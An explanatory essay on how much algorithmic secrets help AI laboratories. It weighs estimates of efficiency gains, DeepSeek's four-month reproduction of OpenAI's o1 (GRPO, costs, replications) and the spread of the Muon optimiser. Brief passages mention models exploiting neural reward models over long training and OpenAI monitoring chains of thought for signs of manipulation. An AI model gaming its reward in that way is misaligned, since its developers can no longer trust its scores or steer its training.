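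He concluded from this that the gaps between laboratories, between countries, and between closed and open models would widen. A few American laboratories would have a lead equivalent to 10 or 100 times as much compute, or more, and open-source developers would have "a much harder time competing".

Aschenbrenner expected the change "in the next couple years", which means by about the middle of 2026, provided the laboratories kept their secrets. He thought they were failing to do so. Without much better security, he wrote, they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or between June 2025 and June 2026.

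This condition makes the forecast hard to test. A wide gap in mid-2026 would support it, but a narrow gap would count against it only if the followers had caught up without leaked or stolen methods.

The argument also combines two kinds of advantage. A more efficient recipe saves compute, so a rival without it can compensate by buying more chips. A lab that found a way past the data wall could build a model that its rivals could not build at any price. The margin of 10 to 100 times measures only savings in compute.

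### What a lead in methods is worth

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by g every year. A developer whose methods are t years behind the leader's then needs this many times the leader's compute to build an equally good model:

compute multiple = gᵗ

Aschenbrenner assumed that efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, so g is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A two-year lead is then worth 10 times the compute and a four-year lead 100 times. This fits his expectation that American laboratories would be "years ahead" if they kept their secrets. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools, and guessed that these were roughly as large as the efficiency gains. If he was right, a lead half as long would give the same advantage.

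Other estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) put it at about 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Epoch AI researchers and two colleagues at Google DeepMind, put it at about 6. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, got 16 or 60, depending on how he averaged his results.

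| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Value of a four-month lead | Value of a one-year lead | Value of a two-year lead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4× | 3× | 9× | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.8× | 6× | 36× | 15 months |
| 16× | 2.5× | 16× | 256× | 10 months |
| 60× | 3.9× | 60× | 3,600× | 7 months |

If methods improve 3× a year, the lowest rate in the table, a follower can make up for being four months behind by using 44% more compute, which a well-funded company can usually find. At 60× a year, the highest rate, it needs almost four times as much compute. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls had raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold. To be set back that much by its methods, a Chinese company would have to be a year behind at the lowest rate, but less than four months behind at the highest.

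The formula gives the value of a lead that already exists, but secrecy creates a lead only if it slows the followers down. Followers do research too. If the leader's efficiency grows by a factor of g₁ a year and the follower's by g₂, a leader that starts level with the follower has this advantage after T years:

advantage = (g₁ / g₂)ᵀ

At Aschenbrenner's rate for the leader, its efficiency advantage reaches tenfold in two years only if the follower makes no progress. If the follower doubles its efficiency each year, the advantage is only 2.5-fold after two years and takes five years to reach tenfold. A leader that improves tenfold a year would be about 11 times ahead after two years of competing with a follower that improves threefold a year. His forecast therefore requires very fast progress by the leader, very slow progress by the follower, or a large head start in 2024 that the released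 models did not show.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different years, parts of training and measures of capability. Ho and colleagues studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023, judging each by how well it predicted text from Wikipedia and an older newspaper collection. They took DeepMind's formula for the loss and let the effective number of parameters and tokens grow exponentially with a model's date. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

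That is a gain of 2.7× a year, with a range from about 1.8× to 6×. The rounding matters over long periods, since a four-year lead is equivalent to 100 times the compute at Aschenbrenner's rate but only about 50 times at 2.7×. The estimate also leaves out post-training. The paper gives methods a smaller role than Aschenbrenner, who called them about as important as compute. It attributes 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and datasets, and the rest to better algorithms.

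A deeper problem with using this estimate to value secrets is that the calculation makes efficiency depend only on the date. It therefore treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any moment, whereas Aschenbrenner argues that some will have better methods than others. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the paper's researchers calls the assumption of equal methods "clearly false" and cites a critic's argument that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

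*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers newer models, and some of the benefit of post-training shows up in its scores. It puts results from many benchmarks on one scale and then fits a line:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the team needed families of models that share a recipe but differ in compute. It had only three, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain is the exponential of 0.297/0.168, or about 6.

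The estimate depends heavily on k, because if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must have produced most of the progress. The estimated gain is about 4× a year using only the Llama 2 family and about 20× using only Llama 3.1. The team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, and gave a full range of 1× to 50×.

Scher avoided k. He chose a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and looked for models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each score with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

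Each line is based on only a few models, so the individual results vary widely, from 2× a year to about 30,000×. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million×.

The choice of target score also affects how important new methods appear. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this problem with an earlier study of image recognition. If the target is easy, old methods can reach it with a bit more compute and new methods look unimportant, but if it is hard, old methods might never have reached it and new methods get nearly all the credit.

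In the discussion below Scher's essay, one reader objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look remarkably efficient. Scher repeated the calculation without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×, and the reader withdrew the claim that the two models had driven the result. The reader still thought 16× was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. Scher's own overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

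A more basic reason for the high figures is that Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a level that someone has already reached. Followers have help that the first developer lacked, such as existing models to distil. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Recent models also use more compute when they answer a question, which training compute does not include.

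Catch-up rates are therefore a poor measure of how much a leader's secrets help it. A high rate may even suggest that secrets help less. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 16-fold in a year, a follower that waits a year can match that model with a sixteenth of the compute, even if its developer never explains how it works. The leader will have moved on by then, but it has to keep making discoveries to stay ahead.

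Annual rates of 3× to 10× seem more suitable for valuing secrets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who can see unpublished methods. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year by comparing the exam scores of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI trained with about as much compute five years later. The same essay's best guess for all of training is 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. At 3× to 10× a year, a four-month lead is equivalent to having 1.4 to 2.2 times as much compute.

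### Small secrets and large ones

A smooth yearly rate can also hide how unevenly progress arrives. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* rebuilt older methods and compared them with modern ones. It found that two changes, the move from recurrent networks to the Transformer and the move to the Chinchilla rule, produced 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The benefits of the smaller changes overlapped. In small-scale tests, multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7×, but all the changes together achieved only 7.9×.

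These results depend on extrapolating trends from experiments of at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10²³ FLOP. The paper does not account for post-training, and it leaves out gains from better data as too uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a hundred secret refinements give a company less of an advantage than it might think, and that being the only one to know of something like the Transformer would give it an enormous advantage.

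Google and DeepMind had published these two changes, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that followers depend on what such companies choose to disclose. The finding also suggests that secrecy hurts followers most when a leader makes a rare, large discovery, the kind he expected at the data wall.

### How secrets spread

A laboratory can lose a valuable secret before it has built up a lead of several years. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He added that researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco, and that articles and rumours claimed to describe the laboratories' latest advances.

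People also take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, as the first researchers at Mistral and xAI had done. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. This is hearsay, but it would have been an obvious move. He also described a case of theft in which, according to an American indictment, a Google employee copied source files into a note-taking app, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private account.

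A researcher can share an idea in conversation, but not a dataset that took a year and a large budget to build. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress in training efficiency comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, and the two networks don't look different enough to explain that. If better data is the main reason, a follower that learns exactly what the leader did may still have to redo most of the work.

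Followers can also rediscover a method without any leak. When one company reaches a new level of capability, the others learn that it is possible and can put people and chips to work on it without risking a year on something that cannot be done. Scher calls this a proof-of-concept effect.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example of the effect of secrecy comes from nuclear research. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite was a promising material for controlling a nuclear chain reaction, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project had no published result to check this against and chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes that this mistake doomed the project. But the Germans had no working graphite reactor to examine, whereas any rival of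 an AI company can buy access to its best released models and try them.

Starting late also has a small advantage, because developers have to settle most of the recipe before training begins. A rival that starts six months later can use six more months of public research, worth about 1.7 times the compute if public methods improve 3× a year. The leader can use the same research in its next run, so the advantage helps followers stay close but not overtake. It also depends on someone publishing their methods, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 a month after Aschenbrenner's essay. Meta's use of a method from Stanford suggests that academic research was somewhat more relevant than he had said.

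Aschenbrenner thought AI laboratories could keep their methods secret, although others believed such secrets could not last. He compared the laboratories to quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical strategies. Several people had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their secrets and their profits. In his view, only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the important details of a breakthrough, and the company could vet them, separate them from other staff and watch them closely.

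The comparison shows that a private company can keep valuable ideas from its competitors for a long time, even when they could be explained in a short conversation. It is a weaker guide to AI, because a trading firm does not have to show anyone its strategy at work. Competitors may see that the firm is profitable without knowing which trades made the money. An AI laboratory has to show customers what its model can do, so rivals can see which problem it has solved. Aschenbrenner also accepted that more people would know the basic idea behind a breakthrough than its details, and the basic idea may be all that a capable rival needs to begin. A test came three months after his essay, when OpenAI released a model called o1 and kept the method secret. Other developers reproduced the method within four months.

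## September 2024 to January 2025: a closed method reproduced in four months

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. Before answering, o1 wrote a long chain of thought, in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI had trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, so it learned from practising on problems as well as from reading text. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with scores close to o1's, and a paper explaining how to train a reasoning model.

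### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, attributed the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning. One chart showed o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school students, rising steadily as OpenAI put more computation into the reinforcement learning. Another showed it rising steadily as the model did more computation on each answer. Both charts plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation. On the 2024 exam, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems at the first attempt, o1-preview 45%, and the finished o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, 74%.

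OpenAI did not say how large o1 was, which problems it was trained on or how its answers were rewarded. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users only a summary. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chains for signs that a model was manipulating people, which meant not training good behaviour into them, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), a rival could turn a base model into a competent reasoner with a limited amount of fine-tuning on the chains.

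Part of the idea was already public. Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as an extension of a 2022 paper's trick of telling a model to think step by step. OpenAI had also published a few example chains from o1-preview, which showed the model correcting itself.

Outsiders still didn't know the training method, and earlier research suggested it was complicated. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers had trained a separate model to grade each step of a solution. AlphaGo had combined learning with a search through possible moves. DeepSeek reported in its January paper that it had tried both approaches and neither had worked well enough, but that a simpler method had.

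### DeepSeek-V3, the base model

Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that a model already gives occasionally, so DeepSeek needed a strong base model before it could begin. Epoch AI considers getting one most of the difficulty. DeepSeek used V3, which it released in December 2024.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. In most layers, one expert processes every token, and each token also goes to eight of 256 other experts. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

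This design works badly if the network keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier developers had added a penalty for uneven choices to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's selection score. After every training step, the system lowers the bias for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The bias affects only which experts the network selects, not how much weight it gives their output.

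V3 also reduces the memory that attention needs. While generating text, a Transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 compresses these into 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position, and reconstructs what it needs later. This cuts the stored data to about one fifty-seventh of the size, which matters a great deal for reasoning models, whose working can run to tens of thousands of tokens. But the method requires more computation. According to Epoch AI, V3's attention takes as much computation as the rest of the network at about 5,000 tokens of context, compared with about 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

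DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits were usual. Shorter numbers use less memory and chips can multiply them faster, but rounding errors can ruin a long training run. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, so that an unusually large value would reduce precision only within its block, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In its report, DeepSeek calls this the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model.

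The experts were on different chips, so the system had to move data between them constantly. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slower connections than the H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI calculates that sending tokens out to their experts could have taken 11 of the run's 55 days, and that all the traffic to and from experts could have taken several times as long. DeepSeek overlapped the traffic with computation and steered tokens towards experts on nearby chips. Epoch AI estimates that it still used only about 23% of the chips' theoretical capacity. Someone who had read the whole report would still have needed engineers who could do this kind of work.

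### R1-Zero and group relative policy optimisation

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models built on V3's base. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, without giving it worked solutions to imitate. It asked the model to put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another, and rewarded it for following this format and for getting the answer right.

Simple programs marked the model's answers. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, a program ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural networks as markers because it had found that a model learns to exploit their mistakes over a long training run.

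Automatic marking saves human labour but takes a lot of preparation. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily judge them. It had no official test cases for 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites, so it used an earlier model to write programs that generated tests. It discarded any test that rejected a solution known to be correct, and kept those that caught solutions known to be wrong.

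The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i and Aᵢ is its advantage. Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

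| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. (The formula gives zero divided by zero in these cases, which programs treat as zero.)

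The full objective for one answer is:

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is the updated model's probability of giving the answer, divided by the probability under the version that generated it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms removes the incentive to push the ratio past those limits. D measures how far the model has drifted from a saved copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β to just 0.001 and updated the saved copy every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the run.

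The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually earn. That network is generally about as large as the model, and the prediction is very hard when the model may switch approach halfway through a long working. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which takes no extra memory. DeepSeek found that PPO could nearly match GRPO on a mathematics test, but only after careful tuning.

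R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step it learned from 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. (The January version of the paper, which covered about 8,000 steps, gave 71.0%.) The model's written reasoning became much longer. Words that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common, though nobody had told the model to reconsider. The result showed other developers that a strong base model, a set of problems with known answers and a training rule that fits in a few lines of algebra were enough to produce most of what o1 could do in mathematics.

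### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese and English, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek turned the method into a usable model in four further stages. The table shows the results after each stage on AIME 2024 and AlpacaEval 2.0. The latter uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday requests with those of a reference model.

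| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3's base with automatic rewards | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuned V3's base on thousands of readable workings | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuned V3's base again, on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
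| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The readable workings came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept those that ended in a correct answer, had V3 tidy them, and paid people to check the results. For the 800,000 examples, it had the Dev2 model answer many problems several times and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation.

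In the last stage DeepSeek had to use neural reward models, because no simple program can check whether a letter is well written. It used them only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer training taught the model to score well on them while its programming got worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that neural rewards come last because they become workable once the earlier stages have made the reasoning robust.

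Most of the reasoning ability came from R1-Zero, the first and simplest experiment. The four additional training stages used for R1 improved the AIME score by only two points, and R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, at 71.5% against 75.8%.

### How close R1 came to o1

The o1 figures below are those OpenAI reported for the December 2024 version. Guo and colleagues copied them because they could not easily access o1 from mainland China.

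| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

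Epoch AI counted 11 results that DeepSeek reported for both R1 and o1, and found o1 ahead on six. Two of those six are different measures of the same programming contest, so if each test is counted once, each model led on five. R1 did best on tests where a program could mark the answers. It trailed o1 most on factual recall, which practice at mathematics would probably not improve much.

Developers may have unintentionally trained on old exam questions, so the 2025 AIME, set after R1's training, is a better test of R1's ability. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its reasoning training, solved 22%. R1 could therefore solve new problems, though slightly less well than o1.

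### What the training cost

Much of the excitement about DeepSeek was about money. The costs below assume a rent of $2 per hour for each chip.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3 | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3's own post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
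| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The widely quoted figure of $5.576 million is the sum of the first three rows. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and because it assumes a notional rent for the chips, it is a poor guide to what DeepSeek paid for them. An inexperienced lab trying to reproduce the model would have spent far more.

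DeepSeek published the last three rows only in the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. In January 2025, Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model generated at each step. It used 65,536, the figure from DeepSeek's earlier work, and estimated that training R1-Zero cost about $1 million. The model actually generated 512 answers per step, 128 times fewer, but the cost was only five times lower than the estimate. This suggests that generating long answers used the chips much less efficiently than Epoch AI had assumed.

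The revised paper also included the learning rates, the number of problems of each type and detailed safety tests. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek said in the accompanying documents that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute. If that figure is right, DeepSeek got close to o1 with a tenth of the compute. Almost all of the saving was in the base model, V3, because R1's reinforcement learning took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. R1's lower price is weaker evidence of efficiency. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens and OpenAI charged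 $60 for o1, but Epoch AI attributes most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

### What others found when they tried to repeat it

The January paper explained the method, but DeepSeek did not release the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, started a project called Open-R1 to recreate them. Without the training settings or the problem set, the project began with the easiest part, collecting R1's solutions to about 220,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuning small models on them. By May 2025 it had matched one of the small models that DeepSeek had made the same way. This confirmed that R1's outputs were useful as training data but did not test the reinforcement learning.

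Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested it in *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, and got 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported using the same base model. They concluded that DeepSeek's paper had left out details essential to the result, and went looking for them.

Four changes raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The largest of the later gains came from fixing a weakness visible in the formula. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt and stops learning from them. The team replaced questions whose answers were all right or all wrong until each batch contained only questions with mixed results. They also counted every token equally, so that long answers carried weight in proportion to their length,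 and made the penalty for overlong answers more gradual. They raised the upper limit on ρ from 1.2 to 1.28 because the tighter limit kept the model from trying unlikely words and made its answers too similar.

DeepSeek had apparently known about the last problem. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives ε as 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, which in practice removes the limit almost entirely, and says that a low value cuts off learning for many tokens. The January paper had left out the value of ε, so outsiders had to work out its importance for themselves. They did so in only two months, then published their code and 17,000 problems.

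*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) was more sceptical of the result itself. The team found that V3's base model already paused to reconsider its answers before any reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek's training strengthened this behaviour rather than creating it. They also found that Qwen2.5 models could answer mathematics questions well without any instructions, probably because their pre-training text included similar questions with answers. Reproductions that start from Qwen2.5 may therefore make the method look easier than it is.

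The same study traced some of the growth in length to a flaw in GRPO. As DeepSeek first published it, the algorithm divides the effect of each answer by its length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training favors longer wrong answers. Without this division and the division by the standard deviation, the model learned equally well and wrote shorter wrong answers. Within ten weeks of R1's release, outsiders had filled gaps in the recipe and improved on it.

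### How much the four months prove

*DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, published in the newsletter Interconnects the day after R1's release, called the model a true replication of o1. Strictly speaking, DeepSeek had replicated o1's results, since OpenAI has never published its method. But Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote on X in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

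Two other companies got similar results. Alibaba had released the weights of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, in November 2024. In DeepSeek's tests it scored 50% on AIME 2024, above o1-preview, but only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, where o1-preview had scored 73.3%. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and reported 77.5% on AIME, also without step-by-step grading or tree search. A leak to one company is unlikely to explain why three got similar results in so short a time. The proof-of-concept effect that Scher described seems a likelier explanation. In another example, from Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months.

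However, four months is how long a well-prepared follower needed. DeepSeek had published GRPO and used it to train a mathematics model before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. It had also spent 2024 developing most of V3's design. Without OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek might still have reached R1, though nobody can say how much later. Work on R1 was at least well advanced by December, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentions using an R1-series model to improve V3's reasoning.

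Counting from September also understates OpenAI's lead. OpenAI called o1-preview an early version and already had the much stronger o1. Reuters had reported in November 2023 on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems, and later identified it as the forerunner of the work that led to o1. If this is right, OpenAI's private lead was well over a year. Secrecy seems to have worked fairly well until OpenAI started selling a model and published two charts showing that the approach was effective.

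OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December 2024, before R1 came out. It reported that o3 scored 97% on AIME 2024 and 88% on GPQA Diamond, far above R1. Customers could not use o3 until April 2025, so R1 was close to the best publicly available models when it was released, but well behind OpenAI's best model.

Some tests that developers had less opportunity to prepare for also showed a larger gap. On ARC Prize's visual puzzles, some of which are unpublished, R1 scored about 16%, roughly half of what o1 scored when allowed more computation. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports results on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that neither R1 nor any other open-weight model had caught up with o1 on these tasks 11 months after o1-preview. R1 was still far better than the models before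 it, but these results suggest that its matching scores in mathematics and programming contests exaggerated how much of o1's ability DeepSeek had reproduced.

DeepSeek also had some luck with timing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* (2025), points out that R1 appeared just before a series of American releases, and when reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a company could still do it cheaply. The second point matters more for whether future methods can be kept secret. R1-Zero cost about $200,000, so a follower could afford to guess, fail and try again, and it could check each guess within days by trying it on a smaller model and using a public exam. A method whose benefit appears only in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would be much harder to rediscover, even for a company that knew it existed.

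## 2025–2026: what open developers publish, and who has stopped

After R1, several developers kept publishing their training methods, so others didn't have to guess at them. Most were Chinese companies that competed with one another but also borrowed ideas from one another and from researchers elsewhere. By July 2025, for example, Moonshot had trained a trillion-parameter model with Muon, an optimiser that an American researcher had described in a blog post in December 2024.

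### Muon, from a blog post to Moonshot

An optimiser is the rule for how each training step changes the weights. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, takes each weight separately, averages its recent gradients and divides by their typical size, so that all weights move by similar amounts.

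Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, treated the weights of a layer as a single table. Each step has three parts:

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = orthogonalise(Mₜ)

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − ηOₜ

G is the gradient, M is a running total of recent gradients in which older ones fade at a rate set by μ, W is the table of weights and η is the learning rate. The middle line is new. Any table of numbers can be split into independent directions, each with a strength. In M, a few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update goes almost entirely into them. Muon keeps the directions but sets all the strengths to about 1. If three directions have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary update moves the layer a hundred times as far along the strongest as along the weakest, while Muon moves it about equally far along all three. Jordan suspected that the weak directions matter for learning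 and that other optimisers neglect them.

Finding the directions exactly is slow on graphics chips. Muon instead scales the table down until no strength exceeds 1, then repeats a calculation made only of multiplications and additions, which turns each strength s into

as + bs³ + cs⁵

With a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71 and 1.11 over the first four rounds, then keeps oscillating around 1. Jordan's version stops after five rounds because a rough answer is good enough. DeepSeek later used eight rounds, then two more with gentler constants (2, −1.5 and 0.5), which bring the same strength to 1.00.

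Jordan and colleagues claimed that models trained with Muon learned over 30% more from each example. PyTorch, the project behind the most widely used software for training neural networks, cites a 35% speedup in a public contest to train a small language model fastest, and about 25% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Muon also stores one extra number per weight, compared with two for AdamW.

Jordan never wrote a formal paper. Many optimisers had beaten AdamW in published comparisons, often because AdamW was badly tuned, and nobody adopted them. A speed contest gave anyone who could tune AdamW better a reason to do so. The post left open whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters trained on more than a trillion tokens. Yuchen Jin, one of its co-authors, later wrote on X that the post had got Jordan a job at OpenAI, which can use Muon without disclosing it.

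Moonshot took up the question of scale within three months. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, made two changes:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η(0.2 × √max(n, m) × Oₜ + λWₜ₋₁)

The term with λ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step so that none grows too large over a long run. The square root corrects for the shape of the table, which has n rows and m columns. After orthogonalisation, the typical entry of an update is 1/√max(n, m), which is about 0.012 for a 7,168 × 2,048 table and 0.044 for a 512 × 512 one. Without the correction, the weights in large tables would therefore change more slowly than those in small ones. Multiplying by the square root and by 0.2 gives both tables a typical entry of 0.2, about what AdamW produces. A developer can then reuse the learning rate already tuned for AdamW instead of running expensive experiments to find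 a new one.

Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. They used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and released the code and several intermediate versions.

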